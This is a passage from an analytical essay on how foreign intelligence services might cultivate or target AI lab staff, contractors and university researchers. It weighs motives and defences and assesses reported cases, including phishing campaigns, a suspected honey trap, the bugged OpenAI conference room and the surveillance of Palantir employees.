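Disputes over military use are similar. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). That dispute was between companies and a government, so it is little evidence of what staff think. The 2018 protest at Google is better evidence. Thousands of employees openly signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. People who object to building AI for their own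 country's military have no obvious reason to help a foreign one.

A false story could get around most of these objections. An employee who would never help a foreign government might describe a worrying safety test to what she believes is a sympathetic research group.

### Where dissent ends and espionage begins

People at AI labs who are alarmed about their work have often said so in public. Axios' *AI+* (2026) described staff at several companies quitting in protest or speaking out in February. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September in order to warn that AI could kill everyone within the decade, and that the company's alignment-science lead publicly agreed with him.

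Employees can dissent in this way without revealing secrets. A whistleblower may have to reveal some, but does so to expose suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, a board member or a journalist. Since 2016, US law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A spy secretly supplies information for another state's use, and normally wants any wrongdoing to stay hidden so that the arrangement can continue. The recipient and purpose of a disclosure therefore distinguish whistleblowing from spying much better than the strength of the employee's disagreement with the lab.

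American prosecutors have used the same statutes against leakers and spies, which is partly why Herbig counts leaks to the press as a type of espionage. Her sample includes Edward Snowden. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired for allegedly sharing confidential information with a safety organisation are also hard to classify. If the allegation is true, they broke their employer's rules, but nobody has alleged that they helped a foreign state.

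A cultivator could use a public post to find an employee who is worried. But an employee who has already shared her opinions publicly has an outlet for them, and a threat to expose them would be useless. Labs that treat critics as suspects may make cultivation easier, because employees who can't discuss their fears at work will be more grateful to a stranger who listens.

### Coercion

Nobody in Herbig's sample who began spying after 1979 did so mainly because of coercion. She says coercion declined because Communist governments in Eastern Europe could no longer threaten people's relatives after the Iron Curtain fell, and because blackmail over homosexuality lost much of its force as American attitudes changed.

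Coercion still happens elsewhere. The Swedish researchers found some cases in Europe, often involving threats. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar who did not co-write the study, told Science Norway that in Ukraine many people cooperate under pressure because they have family ties to Russia. Others first carry out tasks that they don't connect with Russian intelligence, and their handlers then use those tasks against them.

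A government can threaten a researcher's relatives even if the researcher has done nothing wrong. A foreign intelligence service usually can't cancel her visa, but it might threaten to tell her employer something that would get her fired. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. This deadline makes the threat more frightening, but it also gives her a good reason to avoid dubious offers. Having relatives abroad or a temporary visa is not evidence that anyone has pressured her or that she would give in.

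The compromising material used to coerce a researcher could be quite minor, such as a paid call that broke her contract or a job interview in which she said too much. The threat works only while she believes that confessing would be worse than complying, so a lab can make it much weaker by forgiving honest mistakes.

According to Burkett, people who spy under coercion are often angry and do just enough to avoid punishment. That would be a serious problem for an officer who wanted an AI researcher's tacit knowledge, which is useful only if she explains it properly. Forcing her to copy a file would be easier than forcing her to explain what she knows, because the officer might never notice that she had left out an important step.

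There is little evidence that intelligence services exploit these motives at AI labs. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Companies list possible risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that anyone has tried this.

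### Ego

Herbig's idea of recognition includes the private satisfaction of advising somebody important. An engineer could get that satisfaction from an invitation to brief a foreign institute. It might mean more to her now that labs publish less, because she can't get public credit for her best work if it is secret, and on a large team even her colleagues may not know what she contributed.

Feeling overlooked can involve more than vanity. Herbig describes a psychiatrist's interviews with three American spies who had wanted money. The psychiatrist concluded that the usual underlying motive for spying is an intolerable sense of failure, especially among men. Three interviews can't establish that for spies in general, but talented people at a frontier lab might easily feel that they have fallen behind.

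AI researchers already get plenty of sincere admiration, including invitations to speak at conferences and job offers from rival labs, so a stranger's compliment may not count for much. An engineer who resents her manager can also leave for a competitor within weeks, which a disgruntled intelligence officer can seldom do. Ego is probably a better explanation of why someone says too much in one conversation than of why they would spy for years, because correcting an interviewer's mistake or explaining a clever result takes only a moment and feels good.

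### Friendship and romance

MICE has no obvious place for affection. Honey traps are romantic or sexual approaches made to obtain information or leverage. Burkett discusses them under coercion because the KGB used them for blackmail, but someone who helps out of love is not under threat. Herbig's category of ingratiation fits better, and it contributed to a third of the cases in her latest group. People who spied for this reason usually said they were helping someone, often a spouse, lover or friend.

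Affection can also keep a person spying after other motives have faded. In 2000, Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, told his Russian handlers in writing "I hate silence" and complained of "a long and lonely time". Herbig compares his letters to those of a lover who fears rejection.

AI staff are presumably as open to friendship as anyone else, and IANS relays reports of suspected honey traps aimed at them. Friendship also suits their work, since researchers routinely help one another with technical problems and expect help in return. If a contact spends an evening fixing an engineer's code and later asks how her team solved a similar problem, she may want to return the favour, even if she needs no money and has no quarrel with her employer.

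### People who do not know who the client is

MICE was a list of reasons for taking the risks of espionage, but someone who thinks she is advising an investor doesn't believe she is taking any. She does it for the usual reasons people do consulting work, such as the fee or an interest in the questions. BB.lv's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026) reports that Elina Elveborg Lindskog, the Swedish study's project leader, describes "disposable spies", whom a service uses for specific tasks and who sometimes don't know where their information goes.

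A person can also be deceived about who is receiving information and still know that disclosing it is illegal. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave classified information to a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo, who paid for his meals and his gambling in Las Vegas and promised him a share in a future consulting firm. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but it went to China. Intelligence officers call this deception a false flag. Herbig lists Bergersen's motives as money first, then friendship with Kuo and hope of a better career. He didn't want to help China, but he knew he was committing a crime, and an FBI camera recorded him saying that he would go to jail if anyone found out.

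American law makes a related distinction for trade secrets. An engineer completely fooled by a false client would lack the intent or knowledge that the espionage charges against Ding required, but she could still be guilty of ordinary trade-secret theft if she knowingly took her employer's secrets for someone else's benefit.

Deception therefore makes it much more plausible that some AI staff can be persuaded to help. Very few may be willing to betray their employer to a foreign state, but many would answer a technical question for a friendly client. The cultivator risks exposure later, when his questions become sensitive enough to reveal his purpose. Some people stop at that point, but Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, went on to sell secrets. He had already told a fellow sailor that he thought someone was asking him to commit espionage, according to court filings cited by Court Watch.

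## Startups, university labs and data contractors as easier targets

Startups, university groups and data contractors could be easier targets than frontier labs because they hold much of the same valuable information with weaker protection. A frontier lab can train its staff to report odd requests and has people whose job is to read the reports. A startup with five employees may have no such training or reviewers, so its staff may be less likely to become suspicious of a friendly client in time.

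A badly protected organisation is a target only if it has useful information, so an intelligence service has to weigh the value of that information against the cost of getting it. Suppose a service could spend $1 million on cultivating a lab researcher, with a 2% chance of learning something worth $40 million to it. The average return would be $800,000, less than it spent. If $100,000 bought a 30% chance of learning something worth $2 million from a data contractor, the average return would be $600,000, or six times the cost. The contractor would be the better target even though its information is worth only a twentieth as much. But if the researcher knew a method worth $500 million, the same 2% chance would return ten times the cost on average, making the lab the better target.

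These numbers are invented, and no public study seems to have measured the real differences. The table describes typical organisations.

| | Frontier lab | Startup | University group | Data contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Weights, secret methods, plans | Its own methods, sometimes founders' knowledge of a lab | Unpublished results, partners' data, future lab staff | Labs' instructions and their models' weak points |
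| Staff vetting | Increasingly strict | Often just references | Admissions and visa checks | Often just a skills test |
| Security staff | Dedicated teams | Few or none | A central office, far from the group | Varies |
| Openness | Publishes selectively | Needs publicity | Open by purpose | Secretive, but shows its work to thousands of people |
| Turnover | High | High | Students leave after a few years | Very high, as people come and go by project |

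Even companies with security staff make simple mistakes. A draft blog post about Anthropic's Mythos model leaked because the company had left it in a publicly accessible data store, and Fortune (2026) noted that Apple and Google have also exposed internal material by accident.

### Startups

A young company usually hires engineers and salespeople long before it hires a security specialist. Its founders also have to answer strangers, because any message could come from an investor or a first customer. A founder may be a better source than a lab employee, since she knows her company's methods, finances and plans, while most lab staff know only their own part of the work.

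Raising money makes it harder to keep secrets. A sensible investor will ask why the product works, what the team tried before and how long a large competitor would need to copy it. Most venture capital firms refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement before hearing a pitch, partly because they see many similar companies. The founder can hold back details, but a vague pitch may fail. Someone pretending to be an investor would hear the same answers as a real one. Large customers can also ask for a lot of information. A company with three months of money left is in a poor position to insist on knowing who is behind an investor or customer.

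Most AI startups probably have little information that a frontier lab would want to keep secret, and many build their products on models rented from the labs. The main exceptions are companies that former lab staff founded or joined. An engineer who leaves a lab for a startup still remembers which experiments failed, but is no longer protected by the lab's security team.

In 2024 the Financial Times reported that venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital wanted the startups they had invested in to screen staff more thoroughly, according to Saxena's summary in Asia Financial. Google and OpenAI had also tightened their vetting. Sequoia may have been responding to US lawmakers, who had questioned it the year before about its investments in Chinese technology. Strider Technologies sells screening services. It collects data on how foreign agencies target firms, for example through talent programmes,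 and uses AI to flag people for further checks.

Nobody seems to have published how many startups followed the investors' advice. Screening might catch an applicant who is hiding a second employer, but it doesn't protect against strangers who write to the founder or to an honest employee after she joins.

### University groups

Universities exist to spread knowledge, and many of the defences a company can use would defeat that purpose. Visiting researchers come for a term, outsiders attend seminars, and doctoral students must explain their methods to earn their degrees. Stanford University's *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) says that the university does no classified or secret research.

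An intelligence service gains little by befriending a university researcher whose results will be published in a few months, unless it needs them sooner. University groups may be more useful for what companies share with them. A joint project can give academics early access to a model or a company's data under a confidentiality agreement, but the company's security team does not cover the university.

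A doctoral student in machine learning may join a frontier lab within a year or two, and is easier to befriend now than as a senior engineer. The KGB officers described earlier looked for future potential as well as present access. Cultivating students takes patience, and most of those a service befriended would probably end up somewhere of no interest to it.

### The Stanford reports

In May 2025 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accused China of running a wide intelligence-gathering campaign at Stanford, one of the leading universities in AI. *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* begins with a man who called himself Charles Chen and claimed to be a Stanford student. In summer 2024 he messaged a student the newspaper calls Anna on social media, at first about networking. Later he asked whether she spoke Mandarin, urged her to visit Beijing, offered to pay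 for the trip and sent screenshots of a bank balance to prove he could. He wanted her to talk to him only on the Chinese version of WeChat, a messaging app. He also mentioned details about her that she had never told him.

China experts who helped Anna thought he probably worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. According to the newspaper, he had posed as a student for years under slightly different names, and nearly everyone he approached was a woman researching China.

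This looks like attempted cultivation, but Chen was not reported to have approached AI researchers. The newspaper's claims about AI concern people already inside the laboratories. Anonymous faculty members said that China gets civilians, including students, to pass on methods, software and working habits, particularly in AI and robotics. Anonymous experts said that students on Chinese state scholarships must regularly report on their research to Chinese diplomats, and a former White House official said that police in China had called in relatives of people abroad to put pressure on those people. If these accounts are right, a government is coercing its own citizens, which doesn't require a stranger to befriend them first.

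The newspaper's evidence is weaker than its tone suggests. Its article opened by calling Chen an agent of the Chinese Communist Party, although its own experts said only that this was likely. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people, most of them anonymously, and say they looked for corroboration. They used "spying" in a broad, non-legal sense that covers secretly collecting information for any government or organisation, which might include a student's private report on work the laboratory is about to publish.

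The one court case the newspaper relied on is weak evidence of espionage. In July 2020 US prosecutors charged a visiting Stanford researcher with visa fraud, accusing her of hiding that she belonged to China's military. They later expanded the charges, alleging that she had also destroyed documents to conceal her identity. The newspaper called this an espionage incident, but none of the charges was for espionage, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2021.

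Stanford replied that it was looking into the reports and had asked federal law enforcement what action to take. It also said people should distinguish between threats from the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese and Chinese-American students and faculty who had come to learn and contribute.

Elsa Johnson, one of the reporters, told a US House committee in March 2026 that Chen had approached her too. According to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Spies 'Targeted US College Women For Years'*, she said that he had contacted at least ten female students since 2020, and that the FBI had told her he had no connection to Stanford. Her account includes the paid trip and the details she had never shared, and is so similar to Anna's that the two may describe the same case. She believes he worked for the Ministry of State Security, but IBTimes UK notes that the FBI has not said so publicly. IBTimes UK's *Stanford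 Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her* reports that the FBI privately told her it was concerned about surveillance linked to China.

The hearing did not establish who Chen was. *House Hearing Focuses on Espionage*, from NAICU, an association of private colleges, reports that Republicans on the committee worried that rivals could exploit academic openness, while Democrats said the testimony indicated that universities take the threat seriously and already have safeguards. It is fairly credible that someone with a false identity wrote to students at Stanford. It is plausible but unproven that he worked for China, and his choice of China researchers is weak evidence of whether AI students receive similar messages.

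### What data contractors see

Data contractors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor hire people to write questions and good answers, or to judge which of a model's answers is better. Labs use this work to improve models after pretraining. The workers' instructions can reveal what a lab is trying to improve. If a contractor suddenly needs hundreds of tax lawyers to correct a chatbot, its client probably wants the model to give better tax advice.

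Some contractors seem to have known little about the people they hired. A former manager at Remotasks, a platform that Scale AI ran, told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever", according to Futurism. Clients wanted people with certain degrees for some projects, but the manager said nobody checked that workers had them. This is one former employee's account and may not describe how Scale AI or its competitors hire now.

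### Exposures in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and in some cases edit. Its reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). At least seven were confidential Google manuals with instructions for workers on addressing problems with the chatbot Bard, such as its difficulty with complex questions. The xAI material covered at least ten projects, including one that used 700 prompts to improve conversation across many topics. The Meta material included standards for how expressive a chatbot's voice should be.

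Scale AI had also left spreadsheets open to the public that listed workers' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other files recorded pay disputes and people the company had banned by mistake. These files may have been more useful than the manuals to someone cultivating sources, because they identified people with a grievance and showed how to reach them. Nothing suggests that anyone used them this way. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

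Surge AI had a similar problem a month later. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by the company, of websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to train Anthropic's Claude. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out. According to Futurism, Inc. obtained Surge AI's guidelines on how chatbots should handle subjects such as medical advice and hate speech.

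Hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP first attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. In March 2026 the group used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. It was the first to admit a breach, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks such attacks.

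It is uncertain how much data the hackers took. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The gang also published samples that seemed to include internal messages, according to Nolan. But Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the gang had claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor did not answer either reporter's questions about the gang's claims, and Nolan wrote that reports of leaks about customers' secret projects were unconfirmed. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over workers' personal information, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

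Scale AI and Surge AI left files exposed, and Mercor's attackers stole credentials with malicious code. None of these cases involved cultivation. A company that is careless with documents may also be careless about what its staff tell strangers, but the exposures are not evidence that anyone befriended those staff. Journalists or hackers found the exposures, whereas a worker who talked too much would leave little for anyone to find.

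### Do the best secrets stay inside the labs?

Data contractors can work without a lab's model weights or training algorithms. They see questions and grading rules, but normally not how the lab combines their data with other material or whether the data helped. Labs can also divide the work among several suppliers and hide their own names, though Scale AI left Google's branding on some files. The instructions also go out of date. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, so the Bard manuals were probably more than a year old when Business Insider found them.

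This is a good objection about model weights but a weaker one about training methods. Anthropic's figures suggest that most of the improvement from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet came from post-training, for which contractors supply data. A rival that knew what kinds of data a lab was buying could avoid paying for less useful kinds, even if it never learned the lab's algorithm.

The labs reacted differently to the Mercor breach. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, which suggests that it thought something valuable was at risk. Pausing may also have been easier for Meta than for other labs, because it had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI the year before. OpenAI investigated whether its training data had leaked but kept its projects going, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. In July Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20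 billion, twice its October valuation, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. Perhaps these labs decided that little of importance had leaked, or could not easily replace Mercor.

The objection is weakest for knowledge of how a lab's systems work. Anthropic had not given Mythos to Mercor, but information hackers stole from Mercor helped outsiders find the model.

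Weak protection can also make cultivation unnecessary. If a contractor doesn't check backgrounds, a hostile service can have someone apply for the work, and if anyone with the link can open the contractor's documents, the service only has to get the link. It would make more sense to befriend a project manager, who may know what several competing labs are trying to improve.

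## Reported approaches to AI staff

Public evidence that intelligence services are trying to reach AI staff has grown quickly. By early December 2026 it included phishing emails to lab employees, a suspected honey trap at a gym, a recording device in an OpenAI conference room and a Russian man charged with tracking a defence-technology company's staff. Very little of this evidence concerns online cultivation. No public case seems to describe a fake consultancy or recruiter drawing in a frontier lab employee step by step, as the Five Eyes agencies say happens to government staff.

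### Phishing emails to lab staff and policy experts

The best-documented attempt is a phishing campaign from 2024. That May, the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers had emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. The emails came from a free account, had an AI theme and carried an attachment that would install SugarGh0st, a program that lets someone else control a computer remotely.

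In October OpenAI disclosed that a group called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had emailed its employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file that supposedly described the problem. OpenAI said its security controls had kept the messages out of work inboxes, and it called the attempt unsuccessful. Proofpoint had used almost the same name for the group and described the same malicious program, so the two companies were very probably describing the same campaign.

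The link to China is reasonable but not strong. Earlier researchers had found signs that the people using SugarGh0st worked in Chinese, but that doesn't show who gave the orders, and Proofpoint wrote that it had nothing further to strengthen the attribution. Proofpoint was more confident about the purpose. It thought the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, partly because the campaign coincided with news that the US government might limit Chinese access to the technology.

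If Proofpoint was right, someone was targeting individual AI staff two years before the Five Eyes bulletin. This is good evidence that hackers see those employees as a way into a lab, but much weaker evidence that anyone wants to cultivate them, because the sender needed only one click and made no visible effort to start a relationship.

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a July 2026 campaign in which a group the company calls TA419 tried to steal logins from people in American AI policy circles. The hackers impersonated prominent economists, among others. Stan (2026) reported in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that they also posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee.

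The targets in this case were policy experts, who have good reason to answer a message from someone at a lab. A stolen login could have let the hackers read an expert's correspondence with lab staff, and perhaps take part in it. Proofpoint calls TA419 "China-aligned", which is more cautious than saying the Chinese government employs its members.

### Strangers at a gym and on LinkedIn

On 2 December 2026, The New York Times published an investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews with company employees, security experts and former law enforcement officials. According to IANS's summary, an engineer in Google's AI division said a woman had approached him at a gym in New York earlier that year. She told him she was from a small place in California near his home town, and later suggested they eat together near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to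 Google's security team, which concluded that she was most likely a spy.

The engineer spoke anonymously, but a second person confirmed his account to the newspaper, so it is fairly credible that the meeting took place and that he reported it. His account is less useful for establishing who the woman was, because the public has only Google's conclusion and not its reasons. Her claim to come from near his home town may have been true, or she may have studied him and made it up because people tend to like those who resemble them.

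A member of Google's security team also estimated that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled over the past year. The estimate came without totals, so it could mean a rise from five cases to nine or from 50 to 90. Some of the increase may also be due to employees reporting a larger share of approaches, because Google and other labs warned their staff about them this year.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency received about 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in one year and just over 22,000 in the next, a fall of almost a third, according to IANS. But the number of incidents in which it thought foreign entities were seeking sensitive information or technology rose by about 7% over the same period, from just over 2,700 to about 2,900. These figures cover defence contractors and universities with security clearance, so they can't replace a count for AI labs.

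The Times of London reported in October 2025 that China and Russia were using seduction to obtain secrets from Silicon Valley. James Mulvenon, of the consultancy Pamir, told the newspaper that he was receiving a great many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from similar young Chinese women, and that these seemed to have increased recently. A former counterintelligence official described a Russian woman who had married an American colleague at an aerospace company.

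Mulvenon's LinkedIn requests resemble the first step of online cultivation more closely than the meeting at the gym does. But he is an unusual target because he specializes in Chinese espionage, and he does not work at an AI lab. Criminals also use pictures of attractive women to begin romance and investment scams, often on the same sites, and their connection requests look much the same as those from intelligence services.

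### The Nvidia affair

The most prominent alleged honey trap in the industry involves Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, which designs the chips that many labs use to train their models. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 he admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, an executive at the data-centre company Megaspeed. According to reports that Ma cites, US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing.

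Huang wrote to House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy, according to IANS. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Nvidia's board opened an investigation but did not think the affair had compromised national security or company secrets. The board has an interest in that conclusion, though it may have seen evidence that outsiders have not.

On 5 November, three House committee chairmen had described the woman as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. That description relies on the press reports, so it adds little independent support. The officials' belief about the surveillance would be much stronger evidence if they published what it recorded.

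The woman is alleged to have given information to Chinese intelligence, and to have begun or continued the relationship in order to get it. The first allegation could be true without the second, because an intelligence service can take an interest in someone's existing relationship. How she and her partner met is important for deciding whether both are true or only the first, and whether any of this began online. The published accounts give much stronger evidence for the affair than for either allegation.

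Huang's case is also a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer might encounter, because he knows Nvidia's plans and customers and, as Ma notes, had access to President Trump and senior officials. An intelligence service could reasonably devote far more effort to him than to someone who trains models. Ma wrote that Huang had lost his position as chief executive because of the scandal, but IANS and Axios still gave him that title in December.

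### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Many accounts of espionage against technology companies concern people who already worked there. *China's spy network in the Golden State*, a history of Chinese spying in California by Winton and Jarvie, includes engineers at Boeing, a naval contractor and Google. In August, a judge threw out the espionage convictions of the Google engineer, Linwei Ding. A newer case at OpenAI also concerns an insider, but prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

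Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, faces one count of intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder around 30 September 2026, in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days. Its security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

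Investigators say Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build an audio recorder and encrypt its recordings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) described the device as a $14 circuit board and reported that a bag in another room contained a second recorder and Alfozan's identification. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. According to IANS, prosecutors say his computer held hundreds of audio files and that what he intended to do with them "remains under investigation".

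If the allegations are true, this was an insider act, whether or not anyone outside OpenAI encouraged it. The evidence of possible encouragement comes from a court filing reported by WIRED and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unidentified member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May the royal allegedly told him that his country needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors interpret as agreement.

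These messages are perhaps the closest thing in the public record to online cultivation of a frontier lab employee. The royal wrote to Alfozan privately over a long period, offering him work and appealing to his national loyalty. But the messages also fit an ordinary attempt to bring a skilled citizen home. An intelligence officer usually gains more from a source who stays at the lab, whereas the royal seems to have wanted Alfozan to leave. If the messages ran throughout 2025, they also began before he joined OpenAI. Nothing reported so far suggests that the royal asked for OpenAI's secrets or knew about the recorder.

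Prosecutors used the messages mainly to argue that he might flee. They said he had planned to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after his arrest, and that the Saudi government had arranged flights for his family. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, an offer that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 19 October Tse ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

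Five weeks later Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to assume the investigation was complete, according to a CNBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, and the court set a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

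When officials announced the arrest, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, linked the case to one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of "foreign threats". But the charge, which carries up to five years in prison, does not require any foreign involvement, so a conviction would establish only that Alfozan intercepted his colleagues' conversations or tried to. He might have had a commercial or private reason, and prosecutors have not publicly settled on a motive.

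### The surveillance of Palantir's staff

A case announced in November 2026 has a much clearer alleged link to a state. US prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen, of conspiring to act as a Russian agent, acting as an unregistered foreign agent, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The prosecutors did not name the company whose employees he allegedly watched. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, identified it as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and armed forces. Palantir did not respond to a request for comment.

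D'iu's handlers allegedly sent him profiles of particular employees, with their career histories, relatives, home addresses and "strengths and weaknesses". He photographed laptop screens at cafés near the company's office in Palo Alto and, disguised as a food delivery driver, knocked on doors to check who lived there. He also carried equipment that the handlers could control remotely to collect data from employees nearby. It is unclear from the court filings whether the handlers obtained any data.

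Police began investigating after D'iu followed a woman from the office for almost 30 miles. He ran a red light as she tried to get away, and she called the emergency services and sought help from a police car. D'iu told officers he had wanted to ask her on a date. The FBI says he later told investigators that his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland". They allegedly made him three payments of $15,000.

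Profiles that list someone's weaknesses would help a cultivator decide whom to approach and how, but D'iu's alleged tasks were very different. Frightening an employee into calling the police makes her harder to befriend. His handlers may have wanted to harass the staff, break into their computers or prepare something else. According to Miller's *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*, US attorney Craig Missakian described the operation as an effort to "target and harass" employees because the company helped Ukraine.

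In this case, D'iu himself was the person recruited online. Prosecutors say his handlers found him through Telegram, a messaging app, and used it to send him instructions after he entered the United States illegally from Mexico. The FBI described the case as consistent with Russia's growing use of criminals and other "disposable agents". If true, the allegations are strong evidence that Russia will pursue technology workers on American soil, but the apparent reason was the war in Ukraine rather than a wish to learn how to train AI models.

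### False applicants and pressure on employees

Anthropic has acknowledged a different kind of attempt, in which people seek jobs under false identities. The company wrote in its stock-market filing, as quoted by Constantin, that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" in this way. This is more informative than the filing's warning about pressure on existing staff, because it describes something that has already happened.

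The quoted passage does not identify the applicants' employers or motives. Some may want access to secrets. Others may want only the salary, since US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who took remote technology jobs under false names to earn money for their government. A false applicant tries to become an employee, whereas a cultivator approaches current or potential employees. The labs' large recruitment drives make false applications easier to attempt.

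Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring more people for counterintelligence work, which suggests they take the threat seriously. Ma cites workforce data from Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

These hires are better evidence of concern than a general warning in a filing, because the companies have to pay for them. But the increase doesn't necessarily mean that each employee faces more danger. Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring grew about 2.4-fold between 2025 and 2026, while Zeki estimated that its research and engineering staff grew about 2.5-fold a year. The company may have hired security staff in proportion to everyone else. OpenAI's security hiring also grew about 2.4-fold, while Zeki estimated that its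 research and engineering staff nearly doubled.

### What the NSA has said

In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that foreign intelligence threats "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people", as Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. This is the most direct official statement so far. The Five Eyes agencies had not mentioned AI staff in their June bulletin, so the NSA's statement closes an important gap between the official warnings and the claim that lab staff are targets.

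The NSA is well placed to know, since it may be able to read foreign services' messages. But it also used the statement to defend its own conduct, denying reports that it was slowing technological progress and presenting its work with the labs as a way to help them develop AI "at full speed". It gave no examples and named no countries. "Targeting people" could mean sending them malicious emails, watching their homes or offering them consulting work, so the statement supports the claim that foreign services are targeting AI staff but doesn't show that they use online cultivation.

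Other parts of the US government have reorganised their response. In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and others, according to IANS. The New York Times reported that the Trump administration had earlier disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which had brought 25 criminal cases over technology theft and related offences by the end of 2024. A White House official said in response that the administration had taken a series of measures to protect American technology. Court filings provide some of the most detailed evidence about these cases, so changes in what prosecutors pursue will affect how much the public learns.

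### The cases compared

The table covers the main reports and statements, including several that do not directly involve AI lab staff.

| Case | Kind of approach | Main source | What has support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Phishing | Proofpoint and OpenAI | OpenAI confirmed emails to its employees | Whether a state ordered it |
| TA419, 2026 | Phishing | Proofpoint | Hackers impersonated people whom AI policy experts might trust | How closely the group is tied to China's government |
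| Google engineer at a gym, 2026 | In person, suspected honey trap | The New York Times, via IANS | A second person confirmed his account | Who the woman was |
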